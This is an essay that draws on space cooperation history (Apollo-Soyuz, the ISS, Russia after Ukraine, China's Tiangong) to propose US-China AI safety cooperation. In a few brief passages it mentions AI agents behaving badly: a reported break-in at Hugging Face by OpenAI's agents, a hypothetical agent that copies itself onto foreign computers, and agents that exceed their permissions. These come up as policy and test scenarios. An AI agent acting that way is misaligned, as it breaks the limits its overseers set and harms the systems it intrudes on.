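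The American Apollo and Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study a docking between the American space shuttle and a Soviet station, but President Carter's administration let the idea drop as relations worsened. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and martial law in Poland in 1981, President Reagan let the main agreement on space cooperation expire in May 1982. The 1975 flight was a technical success, but it did not keep even the two space programmes working closely together for ten years.

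### How Russia joined the space station

The International Space Station began as a project of the United States and its allies. Reagan invited Europe, Japan and Canada to join in 1984, but by 1993 NASA had spent more than $10 billion on designs and early work without launching anything. That June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had a working station called Mir and long experience of keeping crews in orbit, but very little money.

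In September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine their countries' space station plans. The American government hoped Russian hardware would save time and money. It also wanted to give Russian rocket engineers paid work at home, so that they would be less tempted to help countries such as Iran and North Korea build missiles. Around the same time, Russia agreed to restrict a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. NASA paid Russia $400 million, mainly for shuttle flights to Mir and for American astronauts to live there.

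The results were mixed. American astronauts learned to live in orbit for months, and they and their Russian colleagues dealt with a fire and a collision aboard Mir in 1997. But Russia ran short of money, and its main living module for the new station arrived about two years late. Some Russian organisations still helped Iran's missile programme. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia unless the president could confirm that Russia was trying to stop such help, but it had to make an exception in 2005 because NASA needed to buy seats on Russian spacecraft. It is hard to know how many more engineers would have worked for Iran without the station.

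An AI project could have a similar purpose, since paying skilled people to work on safety would leave fewer of them for more dangerous work. But Russian engineers were cheap to employ in 1993 because their government had nearly stopped paying them, while AI researchers in the United States and China have plenty of well-paid offers.

### Who owns and controls the station

Fifteen governments signed the current agreement on the International Space Station in January 1998. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal control over them and over its own citizens aboard. A Russian company built the first module, but the United States paid for it and owns it. The United States leads the overall management, and the partners try to decide by consensus. Any partner can leave with a year's notice.

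The International Space Station's partners avoid paying each other where they can. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. The United States gets about 77% of the rest, Japan 13%, Europe 8% and Canada, which supplied a robotic arm, 2%. Europe has covered much of its share of the running costs by sending cargo ships. This barter lets each government spend its money at home, as ITER's in-kind contributions do.

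Partners in the International Space Station must exchange the technical information needed to fit its parts together and run them safely. They do not normally have to share detailed designs or manufacturing methods, and they can restrict how others use sensitive data. American and Soviet engineers had taken the same approach on a smaller scale with the docking rings for the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission.

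Neither the United States nor Russia could easily run the International Space Station alone. Large American solar panels supply most of the electricity, some of which goes to the Russian modules. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. Russian engines take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit, and they also raise the station's orbit, which sinks slowly because of the thin air at that height. When the United States grounded its shuttles after losing *Columbia* in 2003, crews could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft for more than two years. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy every seat from Russia until 2020, and the price of a seat rose from a little over $20 million in the 2000s to about $90 million.

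### What happened after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments soon cut most scientific ties with it. The head of Russia's space agency suggested that the International Space Station might fall to Earth uncontrolled without Russian engines. Five weeks after the invasion, the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei still came home on a Russian spacecraft, as planned. That summer NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members on their flights without payment. Russia announced that it would leave the station after 2024, then agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028.

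| Project | Russia's position in 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Partner that owned and ran essential modules | Cooperation continued |
| ITER | Full member, responsible for about 9% of construction | Russia stayed and kept delivering parts |
| ExoMars rover | Supplier of the rocket and the landing platform | The European Space Agency ended the partnership in July 2022; launch slipped from 2022 to 2028 |
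| CERN | Observer without a vote; contributor to experiments | CERN ended cooperation on 30 November 2024 |

Membership rules partly explain why CERN ended cooperation with Russia and ITER did not. Russia has no seat on CERN's council, which consists of European states and Israel, so the council could act without Russia's consent. Russia does have a seat on ITER's council, and the ITER Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Several hundred scientists from Russian institutes had to leave CERN or find a non-Russian employer. CERN still kept its agreement with an international nuclear research institute near Moscow whose largest member is Russia.

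The partners' dependence on each other explains more. The European Space Agency gave up its Russian partner on the rover but kept working with Russia on the station, during the same war and with mostly the same governments. It depended heavily on Russia for both, but a rover can be stored for six years at some cost, while a station with people aboard needs attention every day. CERN could keep its collider running without Russian institutes, whereas ITER would have had to replace parts that Russia had spent years making. Partners seem to stay together when stopping would immediately damage something they value, though four cases only suggest this and don't prove it.

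An AI project could deliberately create this kind of dependence. Each side could run equipment the other needs, or both could be required to unlock the model, as in Forethought's design. The United States and China, however, are moving away from such dependence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip China may buy under licence. China has ordered few of them because it wants to build its own. The station's partners also accepted mutual dependence when they risked losing a laboratory if the other side left, but few governments would accept it for a technology their defence might rely on.

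### China's separate station

China has never taken part in the International Space Station. Since 2011 an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its money to work directly with China or Chinese companies. NASA can make exceptions if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. It made one to let American scientists apply to study rock that a Chinese probe brought back from the Moon. In 2021 the two countries also exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to avoid a collision.

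China finished building its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022. It had planned a station since 1992, so the law did not cause the project. But exclusion did not stop it, and the United States now has no part in how the station operates. Supporters of the law can reply that China might have learned more, sooner, as a partner. People now disagree about AI for the same reasons. Keeping China out protects secrets that China does not yet have, but that protection is worth less each year that Chinese companies keep up.

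### Do joint projects build trust?

People who worked on these projects often say that they made friends and came to trust each other. Tom Stafford and Alexei Leonov, who commanded the American and Soviet crews of the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, stayed close for the rest of their lives, and Stafford later advised NASA on its flights to Mir. But astronauts are a small and unusual group, and their friendships did not stop relations between the two countries from collapsing by 1980.

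Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union usually improved before the two countries took up joint space projects. The test ban treaty came before Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission at the UN, and the docking agreement was signed at the same summit as the first limits on missile defences. A new space agreement in 1987 followed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and Russia joined the station after the Soviet Union dissolved. This timing suggests that large projects follow political thaws. Friendly relations during a project are therefore weak evidence that it built trust, because governments start such projects when they are already getting on.

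One exception is a small project to find ships and aircraft in distress by satellite, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to in November 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, but the four countries carried on. The first satellite, a Soviet one, went up in June 1982, weeks after Reagan had let the main US-Soviet space agreement expire. By September the system had helped rescue the crew of a crashed plane in Canada, and it has since helped save tens of thousands of people. The project may have survived because it needed very little trust. Each country built its own equipment to detect the same emergency signals, and none had to reveal much or wait for the others.

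Systematic research addresses this question only indirectly. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom found that joining the same organisations does not by itself reliably keep countries out of military disputes, though organisations with strong institutions and a role in security were more effective. The evidence on individuals is more encouraging. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of contact between social groups and found that contact usually reduces prejudice, but the effect is modest, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The engineers on a joint project also do not decide whether their governments sign treaties.

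The record does support the smaller claim that joint work gives governments experienced people and designs they can use when relations improve. The shuttle docked with Mir in 1995 using a system that Soviet engineers had developed from the docking rings of the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, and the International Space Station used later versions. Similarly, a safety test that American and Chinese AI researchers agreed on today might save time if their governments wanted a larger agreement in a few years.

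### The United States and China on AI

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen climate talks, while the United States wanted to manage specific risks. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

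Talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, officials who negotiate on trade now coordinate most of the work on AI. They meet often, which should help, but AI safety may become tied to disputes over tariffs and chips. The first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI were due in mid-September, Laurie Chen reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). According to a critical analysis from Tsinghua University in Beijing, China had not set out a clear public agenda, which left the United States to propose most of the topics. The analysis also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to keep talking.

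Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which describe these agreements in nearly the same words, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

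So far, the US-China channel on AI is only an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). Yang thinks people compare it too readily to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas AI models spread through companies and individual users. By September, developers on one popular marketplace were using Chinese models more than all others. Yang therefore prefers the way health authorities track disease, because officials who wait for a call from the other capital might learn of a problem long after it has spread.

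On 10 November Bessent described more ambitious plans. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

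Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the United States tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The leaders' public positions remained far apart, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi wanting AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

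The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Outsiders could not check this by inspecting a weapon, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets. The agreement extends the Biden-Xi principle from nuclear weapons to all major military action, but it is only a statement of intent.

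These talks depend heavily on a few senior people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can create "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The AI dialogue does not yet have a counterpart to the Apollo-Soyuz engineers, who met regularly for three years and had the authority to settle technical details.

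### China's own AI organisation

China has also started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the founders. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an intergovernmental treaty body. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are much broader than building something together, and they do not commit members to share a model or a data centre.

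Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and welcomed it, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The United States, which leads the rival Pax Silica group, has considered telling its partners that they cannot belong to both. The two groups resemble the separate space stations more than the shared one. They could still cooperate on narrow matters, as NASA and China did around Mars. A country that belonged to both groups would be a useful go-between, but American pressure could leave no country in both.

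### An AI counterpart to the docking test

A good first joint task for the United States and China would be useful even if no further cooperation followed, and would not force either country to expose its best models. The docking rings used in the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission met similar conditions for the United States and the Soviet Union. Three possible tasks would require progressively more from Washington and Beijing.

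| Task | What each side would reveal | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Practise responding to invented AI incidents | Who answers, how fast, and what counts as serious | Whether a warning reaches people who can act on it |
| Run the same safety test on a model that anyone can download | Test methods and results | Whether both can measure a fault in the same way |
| Measure a training run in each other's data centres | The chips and power use at one site | Whether visitors can check how much compute a run used |

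The practice exercise would be cheapest, and it would force both governments to answer the staffing and threshold questions they have left open. Each might send the other a report of an invented case, such as an agent that had copied itself onto a foreign company's computers. They could then see how long the report took to reach an engineer and what information the engineer still lacked.

Running a common test of an AI model would be closest to the Apollo-Soyuz docking. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so both sides could study one without giving up a secret. They would first agree on a task, a definition of failure and a number of runs. Each side would then build its own version of the test, as the Americans and Soviets each built their own docking ring, and compare results with the other. The test should measure something like whether an agent stays within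 its permissions, since a test of how well a model designs weapons or attacks computers could teach the other side how to do it.

Agreeing on the number of runs matters because results from small samples vary widely by chance. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of runs. If each laboratory runs the test 100 times, it should expect two failures on average, but it has roughly a one in seven chance of seeing none and about the same chance of seeing four or more. One side could report that the model is perfectly safe and the other that it is worrying, even though both did the work honestly. With 5,000 runs each, both would usually find between 80 and 120 failures, or 1.6% to 2.4%, and a much larger gap between their results would point to a real difference in method.

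The common test would not show how either country's most advanced models behave. It could also reveal how good each side is at finding faults, which a rival might use to hide faults. These drawbacks are small compared with those of sharing a frontier model, and each government could withhold its best methods.

Nuclear test monitoring is a better precedent for the measurement task than Apollo-Soyuz. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and did not ratify the treaty. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring their own instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The treaty, with new verification rules, came into force in 1990. For AI, each country could carry out a training run at one of its data centres. Visitors from the other country would estimate the compute from the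 number of chips, their power use and the running time, and the hosts would then reveal the true figure.

A successful trial would show that inspectors can measure a declared run, but not that they could find a hidden one, and hidden cheating is what makes restraint agreements so hard to keep. Still, inspectors who cannot measure a declared run have no chance of finding an undeclared one. The trial would also require both governments to let foreign experts into a building full of valuable equipment, so it would probably have to come last, perhaps at a site built for the purpose.

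### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that the incident channel works would be a warning that embarrassed the sender. If an American or Chinese company lost control of an agent, investigators could later compare when the company, its government and the other government each learned of it. A warning sent within hours, before journalists had the story, would suggest that both sides valued the channel. The evidence would be stronger if the warning came during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, because most earlier projects between rivals began when relations were improving. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a written agreement that named technical staff would be a modest sign of progress.

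Historians could also test the two views of trust more fairly by listing the joint projects that rivals have proposed, including those that failed or never started, and measuring relations for several years before and after each. Some projects end for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a failed rocket or a budget cut at home. If countries whose projects survived later had better relations with each other than similar countries whose projects ended for such reasons, that would be good evidence that working together builds trust.

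Small joint tasks on AI would show whether rivals can take on larger ones. The United States and China could share a serious project if they completed a common safety test, kept cooperating after one of them tightened its export controls, and then agreed to measure runs in each other's data centres. If they stopped at the first quarrel, a shared laboratory would probably do the same, unless both had come to depend on it as much as the crews in orbit depend on their station.
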